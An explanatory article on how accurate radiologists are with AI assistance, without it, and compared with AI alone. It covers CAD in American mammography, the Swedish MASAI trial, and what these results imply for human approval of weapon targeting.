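# Doctors Assisted by AI Compared with AI Alone, and What the Results Mean for Human Supervision of Targeting

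## The three-way comparison and how accuracy is measured

Doctors have used computer programs to help read medical images since the late 1990s, and more recently they have begun giving written case histories to language models. A program that reads images is usually a classifier, which assigns each case to a category, such as cancer or no cancer, generally with a score for how likely that category is. Researchers can measure accuracy, or how often the answer is right, on the same cases for the program alone, a clinician working without it, and an assisted clinician, who sees the program's output and then gives the final answer.

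The third score is not always the highest, even though the assisted clinician has the program's output as well as their own judgement. A clinician may abandon a correct answer because the program's answer was different, or overrule the program when it was right. If this happens often enough, the assisted score will fall below that of the AI alone, which means the program's output scored as the final answer with no human changing it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore treats the practical question as whether the assisted human, the human alone or the AI alone should make the decision.

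The same choice arises with weapons. Some weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) recounts how states have argued for more than a decade about how to regulate them. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, agreed only to continue work for two more years. The convention's group of governmental experts had proposed, in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), that states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording can be read as requiring less than a person's approval of each target. In a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegation says it does not read such language as requiring constant direct human control. Many other proposals call for a person to approve what a targeting classifier selects.

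People want human approval partly for legal and moral reasons, since someone has to answer for a death. But some advocates also expect it to reduce mistakes. The Iranian outlet ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* reports that Kirsten Gillibrand, a US senator, called for stronger human oversight and warned of targeting errors that could kill civilians. Others doubt that approval would prevent such errors. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) covers a congressional hearing where the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Researchers can measure whether human approval removes errors, and medical researchers have long done so.

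### Sensitivity, specificity and rare conditions

A reader of mammograms (breast X-rays) can be wrong in two ways, so measuring the reader's accuracy takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the reader flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader leaves unflagged.

Take 1,000 women who come for breast screening, of whom 6 have cancer, and a reader with 85% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The reader finds 85% of the 6 cancers, which is 5.1, and clears 91% of the 994 healthy women, which is about 905. In whole women:

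| | Has cancer | No cancer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 905 | 906 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Among the 1,000 women, the reader finds 5 cancers, misses 1 and raises 89 false alarms. Only about 1 flag in 19 is right, despite the respectable percentages, because the 9% error rate applies to 994 healthy women and the 85% success rate applies to only 6 women with cancer. Raising specificity by one percentage point would spare about 10 women a false alarm, while raising sensitivity by one point would find an average of 0.06 more cancers. If half of the women had cancer, the same reader would find 425 cancers and raise 45 false alarms, so about 9 flags in 10 would be right.

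Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is nearly useless here. The reader in the example classifies 91% of the women correctly, but a program that cleared everyone would classify 99.4% correctly and find no cancer.

The example slightly understates radiologists' accuracy. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, reports sensitivities from 55% to about 91% for various kinds of mammography and specificities from 84% to 97%, with most specificities near 96%. At 96% specificity, the false alarms in the example drop to 40, still about 8 for every cancer found. The assumed frequency of cancer is realistic. Among 22,673 women in the screening data behind *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, radiologists found 115 cancers at screening, and another 15 were found within a year of an unsuspicious mammogram,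 for a total of 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a conference settled the doubtful ones. The programme recalled 3.1% of the women, or about 6 for each cancer found at screening.

Those 15 late diagnoses are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, after a screen that did not detect them. Screening programmes use them to learn what they missed. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, which covers Taiwan, counts a mammogram as a false negative if the reader passed it and the woman was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. That count excludes a slow tumour that nobody notices for three years, so published sensitivities are probably somewhat too high.

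### Thresholds and the AUC

A classifier that gives scores has no single sensitivity or specificity until someone picks a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

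The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two women with cancer score 80 and 40, and three women without it score 60, 30 and 10. There are six ways to pair a woman with cancer and a woman without it. The woman with cancer has the higher score in five of those pairs (the exception is 40 against 60), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

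The AUC doesn't account for how rare a condition is, because it compares one sick case with one healthy case at a time. A program with an excellent AUC can still produce many false alarms when only 6 in 1,000 cases are cancer. Comparing clinicians with programs is also awkward, because a clinician's yes-or-no answers give a single point rather than a curve. Researchers therefore either ask clinicians to rate how suspicious each case is, or set the program's threshold to match the clinicians' specificity and then compare sensitivities.

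The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) say a radiologist should flag a case when the odds of the condition exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the radiologist should flag any woman whose odds of cancer are better than 1 to 20, a probability of roughly 5%. For a weapon, the false alarm is presumably the worse error. Someone who thinks killing a civilian is 20 times as bad as letting a real target go should want odds of 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, before approving a strike.

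### Augmentation and synergy

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a statistical pooling of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards for human-AI teams, augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy is the stronger standard and means that the human with AI does better than either alone. If a doctor scores 70% unaided and 78% with a program that scores 85% by itself, that is augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that most people who speak of the potential of such teams have synergy in mind, since otherwise one would simply use whichever of the human or the AI is better.

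Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn synergy into bookkeeping. For every case they note whether the human's own first answer was right, whether the AI's output was right and whether the final answer was right, which gives eight possible patterns. To compare the final answers with the AI alone, only two sorts of case matter. Call it a repair when the AI was wrong and the final answer is right, and a spoiling when the AI was right and the final answer is wrong. Then:

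assisted correct answers = AI-alone correct answers + repairs − spoilings

An assisted clinician is more accurate than the AI alone only if the clinician corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. Similarly, an assisted clinician is more accurate than an unaided one only if the AI's help corrects the clinician's wrong first answers more often than it leads them to abandon right ones. Synergy requires the assisted clinician to be more accurate than both the AI alone and the unaided clinician.

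The more accurate a program is, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on it. If a program is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, a clinician who corrects half of its 100 errors gains 50 cases, but loses the whole gain by wrongly overruling 50 of the 900 correct answers, under 6% of them. If the program is right on 990 cases, correcting half its errors gains only 5, and wrongly overruling about one correct answer in 200 cancels that gain. To improve on such a program, the clinician must be able to tell which outputs are wrong, perhaps because they have information the program lacks, such as the patient's history. A person who can only veto a targeting classifier's outputs has even less scope to improve the results, since a rejection can prevent a wrongful strike but cannot identify a target that the classifier missed.

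The three-way comparison requires a score for the AI alone, which many studies never measure. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Only 171 of those effects come with a score for the AI alone. The other 1,784 can show whether people did better with the AI than without it, but not whether the AI alone would have done even better. A headline that AI "improves doctors' accuracy" usually reports augmentation, and it can be true even if the doctors made the AI's answers worse.

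### What each kind of study can show

In a reader study, clinicians read a fixed set of past cases whose true diagnosis is known, with and without the program's output. Often the same clinicians read each case twice, with a gap between readings so that they forget the cases. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks. The program can run on the same cases, so a reader study can score clinicians alone, the program alone, and clinicians using the program, and so test for synergy. No other common design does this cheaply.

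The main weakness of reader studies is the mix of cases. At the rate cancer normally occurs in screening, a set with 60 cancers would need 10,000 mammograms, so researchers add extra sick patients. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes a study in which 30 radiologists and residents judged 120 chest X-rays, half of them with a malignant nodule. Readers who sense that disease is common in the set may flag more freely than they do at work, and their mistakes harm no patients. Some reader studies don't use a real AI program, and the researchers write the suggestions themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that one such experiment measures how doctors respond to purported AI advice, which is different from testing a deployed tool.

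A biopsy can show whether a patient has breast cancer, but most conditions that a chest X-ray might show have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had five experienced specialists assess each case and treated their combined opinion as the "known" diagnosis, so accuracy here means agreement with the panel.

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers study real clinics before and after they adopt a program, ideally alongside clinics that did not adopt it. The patients are real, disease is as rare as in ordinary practice, and doctors have their usual amount of time. But other things also change over the same years, such as the X-ray machines, the staff and the group of women who attend. Clinics that buy software early may also have differed from the rest beforehand. And the record of who had the disease is incomplete, because doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they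 already suspect of having it. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It makes the AI alone particularly hard to score, because nobody followed up many of the cases that the program would have flagged and the doctor did not.

A randomised trial removes the first of these difficulties. It assigns patients at random to a reading with or without the program, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the program and how people used it. Screening trials need many tens of thousands of women, however, because chance can hide even a large improvement in a smaller trial. With 10,000 women in each group and 6 cancers per 1,000, a reader with 85% sensitivity finds 51 cancers. Raising sensitivity to 95% would increase the count to 57, but chance alone moves a count of that size by about 7 in either direction. These trials also seldom include a group whose care the program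 alone decides, because few hospitals would permit it, so a trial can be excellent evidence of augmentation without showing whether there is synergy.

Researchers can also randomise clinicians instead of patients and give them vignettes, which are written cases with a known answer. Such an experiment assigns participants at random, as a trial does, but is otherwise a reader study and is just as removed from clinical practice.

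### Automation bias and automation neglect

When the assisted score falls short, the clinician may have trusted the program too much or too little. Automation bias, first described among pilots, means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not detect it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output, for instance by ordering a biopsy of a harmless spot that the software marked.

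Automation neglect means giving a machine's output less weight than its record of accuracy warrants. For example, a radiologist may have good evidence that a program outperforms most colleagues and still barely shift an estimate towards the program's. Neglect can be identified only over many cases, because overruling a single output is sometimes correct. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its valid findings. A general warning to distrust the machine would therefore probably reduce automation bias but worsen neglect.

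## Computer-aided detection in American mammography, 1998 to 2015

The first diagnostic software that radiologists used on a large scale was computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. American clinics adopted it before there was good evidence that it helped in ordinary practice, and researchers took more than a decade to find out whether it did. Clinics have since replaced CAD with deep learning programs, so CAD's error rates do not apply to current software. *Switching from CAD to AI improves performance of screening DBT*, a study of three-dimensional mammograms, describes one community clinic that made this change.

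### How CAD worked

The radiologist first read the mammogram without help. The software then displayed its marks, and the radiologist rechecked each marked spot and decided whether to change the reading. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required radiologists to read the images before seeing the marks. The software missed some suspicious areas, so radiologists were also not supposed to drop a finding just because the software hadn't marked it.

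If radiologists kept to these rules, CAD could change a reading only from no recall to recall, so it could not lower sensitivity or raise specificity. Its value therefore depended on how many more cancers radiologists found with it for each additional false alarm.

Almost every mark was false, because cancer is so rare in screening. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the number of false marks at 2 to 4 per mammogram. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, 6 have cancer. If the software makes 2 false marks per woman and marks three quarters of the cancers, it marks 4 or 5 cancers and 2,000 harmless spots, so about 1 mark in 450 is right.

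Most of the software's few correct marks are also redundant, because they are on cancers the radiologist has already found. A radiologist with 85% sensitivity finds about 5 of the 6 cancers in every 1,000 women and misses an average of 0.9. If the software marks three quarters of the missed cancers, it makes about 0.7 useful marks per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 3,000 false marks. Lehman and colleagues reach a similar ratio by assuming that CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth, which they call the most optimistic view.

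A useful mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012), a study of cancers that radiologists had missed, found that radiologists ignored more than two thirds of the software's prompts. If they act on one useful mark in three, the 0.7 falls to a little over 0.2, or one extra cancer in about 4,500 mammograms. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would wait more than two years for that cancer and dismiss about 9,000 false marks in the meantime. Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on the study, quotes the researchers' estimate that a radiologist might need to read several thousand mammograms to find CAD useful. When the benefit is so infrequent, it is hard to see how anyone could learn to trust the marks.

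### Approval, payment and spread

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. The early supporting studies took place in laboratories and, according to Lehman and colleagues, measured how often the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. Such tests measure the sensitivity of the software alone, so they cannot show how a radiologist will respond to the marks.

In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, increased its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues also found a rise in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammograms to cancer registries. Digital mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% of the network's screening mammograms in 2003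 to 83% in 2012, although part of that rise reflects the replacement of film by digital images. The timing suggests that payment did more than evidence to spread the software. Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid over $20, so the country was spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

Some clinical evidence was encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5% and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. Of 49 lesions, the radiologist detected 41 and the software 40. Each evidently found some that the other missed, as a good second reader should. But the radiologists recorded a first reading before looking at the software's marks, so the second count of cancers could hardly be lower than the first. A radiologist who knows that the software will check the images may also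 take less care over the first reading, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

### Results from ordinary clinics

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a much larger study, covering 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the facilities saw only 156 women with cancer after adopting the software, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists detected 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after.

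After adjusting for differences among patients, radiologists and facilities, Fenton's team estimated an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. A lower threshold for recalling women could by itself explain higher sensitivity with lower specificity, but the AUC helps to separate a change in threshold from a change in accuracy. The radiologists therefore seemed to have become worse at telling cancer from harmless tissue. The team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected. Before CAD, about 1 in 24 recalls at the same facilities had led to a cancer diagnosis.

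The additional cancers may also have been less dangerous. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of cancers detected. It generally progresses more slowly than invasive cancer, and it often appears as specks of calcium, which CAD is good at marking.

This was a before-and-after comparison, with the weaknesses of that design. But a drift back towards average performance would not explain the result, because the seven facilities started with higher specificity than the 36 that never adopted CAD and fell below them after adopting it.

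Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, repeated the earlier study with more data. The new study covered 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms, taken at 90 facilities from 1998 to 2006, according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that CAD was again associated with lower specificity, and that a smaller share of recalled women had cancer when it was used. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without CAD.

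CAD's defenders had two replies. The first, which was reasonable, was that Fenton had tested old software on film. In *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the consultant Bonnie Rush says that newer versions were more sophisticated and made fewer false marks. The second was contrary data. Matthew Gromet, who headed breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, reviewed 231,221 screening mammograms and found that CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) presents his results as a reason for sceptics to reconsider. The results carry less weight than the number of mammograms suggests, because they came from a single practice and Gromet did not assign mammograms to CAD at random.

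Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the overall result.

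The loss of specificity that Fenton found had therefore disappeared, but computer-aided detection still showed no benefit. The software may have improved, as the defenders would expect, or radiologists may have learned to dismiss its marks.

The most worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment, the odds of a radiologist detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between those who use CAD and those who don't.

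CAD could not have lowered sensitivity if radiologists had followed the rules. They may have read less carefully at first because the software would check their work, or they may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study, by Taplin and colleagues, that supports the second explanation. Radiologists in that study made omission errors, a form of automation bias. They were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if it contained no calcium and CAD had not marked it.

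The evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers is thin, however, and much weaker than the evidence that it brought no benefit. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At the rate with CAD, they would have missed about 38, so the result depends on roughly 14 cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.29 to 0.97, which barely excludes 1, the value for no difference. Lehman and colleagues themselves advise caution about the finding of harm.

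### The British trial

The best evidence in CAD's favour came from Britain, where two readers normally examine each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to different reading arrangements. Most of them had their mammograms read both ways, so it mainly compared two readings of the same images.

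In the trial, one reader with CAD found almost exactly as many cancers as two readers did, 7.0 per 1,000 women compared with 7.1. Among 28,204 women with usable results, the two methods together found 227 cancers, according to a summary by NEJM, the journal that published the trial. The separate rates correspond to about 198 and 199 cancers, so each method must have missed nearly 30 that the other found. The recall rate was about half a percentage point higher with CAD. When two readers disagreed, a third reader or a further pair settled the case, which probably helped to keep recalls down.

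The trial did not compare one reader using CAD with one reader working without it, as the American studies did. Double reading usually finds 4% to 14% more cancers than single reading, so a single reader with CAD who matches two readers has presumably gained something from the software. Lehman and colleagues' sensitivity figures make a gain of that size unlikely in American clinics.

The American data may explain the difference, because nobody assigned women to CAD at random, and Lehman and colleagues concede that radiologists may have used it more for difficult mammograms. How the British readers used the software may also explain it. In the British trial, the size of each mark showed how likely the software rated cancer at that spot, so readers had a reason to take some marks more seriously than others.

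### How CAD performed alone

CAD's makers never intended its marks to be final diagnoses, but researchers did score the software alone. Three tests on selected cases allow a rough three-way comparison. Each pair of figures in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent. For the software alone, a case without cancer counts as a false alarm if it has any mark.

| Test | Readers unaided | Readers with CAD | CAD alone |
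| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toronto, five experienced readers | 79 / 73 | 80 / 72 | 94 / 39 |
| Toronto, five trainees | 71 / 65 | 74 / 62 | 94 / 39 |
| Italy, 19 radiologists | 32 / 83 | 42 / 76 | 52 / 18 |
| DMIST cases, 14 radiologists (iCAD software) | 49 / 89 | 51 / 87 | 75 / unclear |
| DMIST cases, 15 radiologists (R2 software) | 51 / 87 | 53 / 86 | 73 / unclear |

Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists top computers in breast cancer screening* reports on the Toronto test, which used 220 mammograms, 70 of them with cancer. The Italian test, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, was harder because all 31 of its cancers were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and the radiologists read the earlier mammograms that had passed as normal. CAD helped the radiologists find more of these cancers, but all 19 also recalled more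 women.

The software had the highest sensitivity in every row, but that is nearly meaningless without the specificity. A screening programme that recalled every woman whose mammogram the software marked would have recalled about 606 of the 994 healthy women in the earlier example at the Toronto figures, and about 815 at the Italian figures. CAD alone was never a serious alternative to a radiologist, so the benchmark for assisted radiologists was their own unaided performance.

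The last two rows come from Elodia Cole and colleagues at the Medical University of South Carolina, whose work Yee (2014) describes in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*. They took cases from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which had not used CAD. Each group of radiologists read 300 cases, half of them with cancer, first without the software and then with it. The average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72 in both groups, a difference that chance could explain. Yee gives false-positive detection rates of 0.79 and 0.77 for the two programs. If those are shares of the cases without cancer, the programs' specificity was a little over 20%.

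The researchers had reason to expect a larger improvement. In *Assessing the stand-alone sensitivity of computer-aided detection with cancer cases* (2012), each program marked 119 of 161 cancers on DMIST's digital mammograms, while the trial's own readers had caught 69. In the later test, the iCAD software marked 75% of the 150 cancers and the average unaided radiologist found 49%, so the software must have marked at least 39 cancers (26% of the total) that this radiologist missed. Yet with the software's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by only two percentage points, or 3 cancers, and they left their rating of the case unchanged about 98% of the time.

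A bare mark gave the radiologists little to go on, so "automation neglect" may be the wrong term for this. In the Italian test the software marked 82% of the cases without cancer, so a mark was very weak evidence that a woman had the disease. A radiologist who dismissed nearly all the marks was usually right, but had no good way of picking out the few that pointed to cancer.

In a Yale study, radiologists read 5,875 consecutive screening mammograms from 2005 and identified 735 lesions that they judged to need action. CAD had marked only 48% of them, including 65% of the calcium deposits and 43% of the masses. The study used the radiologists' own readings as the standard, so it cannot show whether they were more accurate than the software, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that they were, and Diagnostic Imaging reports it that way. At ordinary screening rates, perhaps 30 of the women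 had cancer, so most of the 735 lesions must have been harmless. An unmarked lesion may therefore have been a mistake by the software or a false alarm by the radiologist. Still, the radiologists and the software disagreed often enough to give a good reason not to rely on CAD alone.

### Showing the marks only on request

If radiologists had trouble because true marks were buried among false ones, a different display might help even with the same software. Dutch researchers tried one in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*. They started from evidence that radiologists more often see a cancer and judge it harmless than fail to notice it. In those cases, marking the location is little help because the radiologist has already looked there.

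Their workstation showed the software's marks only where a reader clicked. When a reader clicked on a spot they were unsure about, the software outlined anything it had detected there, in a colour that showed how suspicious it rated the finding. Nine readers, four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with mammogram training, read 120 cases with and without this help. Forty of the cases had a cancerous mass that screening had originally missed. The researchers measured the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10% of healthy cases.

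The average rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, and reading took about a second longer per case. Readers never clicked on half of the false marks, so those could not distract them. They clicked on all but about 5 of the 41 correct ones, which supports the idea that complete oversights were fairly rare. The non-radiologists improved much more, from 25.2% to 39.2%, than the radiologists, who went from 24.9% to 29.3%. One of the four radiologists did worse.

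The researchers also took a weighted average of each reader's unaided suspicion score for a spot and the software's score for the same spot. This raised the radiologists to 32.7%, somewhat more than they achieved by consulting the software themselves. The radiologist who had done worse with the software rose from 30.2% to 37.0%. This is weak evidence, from only four radiologists, that people give the software's ratings the wrong weight. The non-radiologists did better when they consulted the software themselves than when their scores were averaged with its scores, and across all nine readers the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

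This was a small laboratory study of one kind of cancer, and the Dutch researchers did not compare their display with ordinary prompts. They cite a similar earlier experiment in which prompts did not significantly help readers with limited training. Their display also hid marks unless a reader asked about them and added a suspicion rating to the marks it showed, and either change could account for the improvement. In the British trial, readers saw the marks without asking, but the size of each mark indicated how suspicious it was. The Dutch researchers suggest that this rating may have contributed to the British trial's good result.

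## AI in European breast screening: the Swedish trial and the designs around it

The deep learning systems that replaced CAD learn from large collections of past mammograms. They are accurate enough that some screening programmes use their scores to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this arrangement in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.

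### How the AI score allocated readers

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. After each woman's mammogram, a computer assigned her to one of the two groups. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

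Radiologists knew the score when they began reading. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots and rated each one from 1 to 98, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. At least one person read every mammogram, and people made every decision to recall.

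The researchers showed radiologists the scores in order to bias them. They expected radiologists to become more lenient with low-scoring mammograms, which would reduce false alarms, and more suspicious of high-scoring ones, which would reduce misses. Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group suggest how much information the score carried:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
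| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

(The program failed to score the other 306.) A faint shadow warrants a recall far more often in a woman from the last row than in a woman from the first, where it is probably harmless. But radiologists who see a score of 2 may stop looking carefully and miss cancers, which would partly explain the low cancer count in the first row.

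### Readings and cancers found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The reduction was less than half because high-scoring mammograms still needed a second reading and some cases went to consensus meetings.

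The radiologists using AI did far fewer readings and found more cancers, 338 compared with 262. This was an increase of 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The number of false alarms was almost the same, 772 compared with 765. CAD had never produced a comparable improvement in ordinary American clinics.

The advantage seems to have grown during the trial. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues counted 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a 20% difference that chance could explain. Subtracting these from the final counts leaves 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the women who joined later, a difference of nearly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the program and came to trust it more as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled. That is plausible, but the later counts are small enough that the growth could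 be due to chance.

### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that screening is better, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

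MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a small margin fixed in advance. This design suits a method that has some other advantage, which here was saving radiologists' time. The MASAI researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, a ratio of 1.20 between the rates with and without AI. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed the test because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

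The trial narrowly passed its non-inferiority test, and would have failed with a margin of 15%. The choice of margin is a judgement about how many missed cancers are acceptable for a given reduction in workload. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University nonetheless used the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. Gommers and colleagues are more careful, saying in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show superiority.

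Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (the other 82 were interval cancers) and 262 of 355 in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Those totals are odd, because two large random groups should contain about the same number of women with cancer. Chance typically produces a difference of about 28 between two such counts, and this difference is 65. The control group probably contains tumours, not yet detected, that match most of the extra 65. Some of those tumours will be found at a later screening, and AI will have found their counterparts early. Others would never have caused problems, and finding tumours like these does harm by leading to needless treatment.

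The evidence is mixed on whether the additional cancers detected with AI were dangerous. Hernström and colleagues point out that low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase (3 cases in each group), and that 12 of the 21 additional in situ ductal cancers were high-grade. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 compared with 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), as would be expected if dangerous tumours were being detected early, but they present these differences as descriptive only.

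### Why MASAI cannot test for synergy

MASAI is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists, but it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI because, like most screening trials, it had no group in which the AI's output was the final answer. Radiologists in the AI group saw the AI's risk scores and marks and also read most mammograms without a colleague, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these changes. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI program and one make of mammography machine.

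The interim figures give a rough idea of what the radiologists contributed. If every score of 10 had meant an automatic recall, the programme would have recalled 2,875 women instead of 861 and found at least 208 of the 244 cancers. That would have meant over four times as many false alarms and, as far as anyone can tell, fewer cancers found. However, the researchers chose that cut-off to decide who needed a second reader, and a sensible cut-off for recall would be higher.

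The "extra high risk" group is more informative. The program gave this warning, its strongest, for 490 women, and radiologists were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. They recalled only 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer, and rejected the other 301 warnings. The recall rate among flagged women was almost the same in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues take it as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. Most of the rejections were presumably right, since recalling all 490 women would have produced up to 354 false alarms instead of 53. But the 301 women had no further tests at the time, so some of the rejected warnings may have been correct. Counting the cancers later diagnosed in these women would show how many.

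### AI alone on past mammograms

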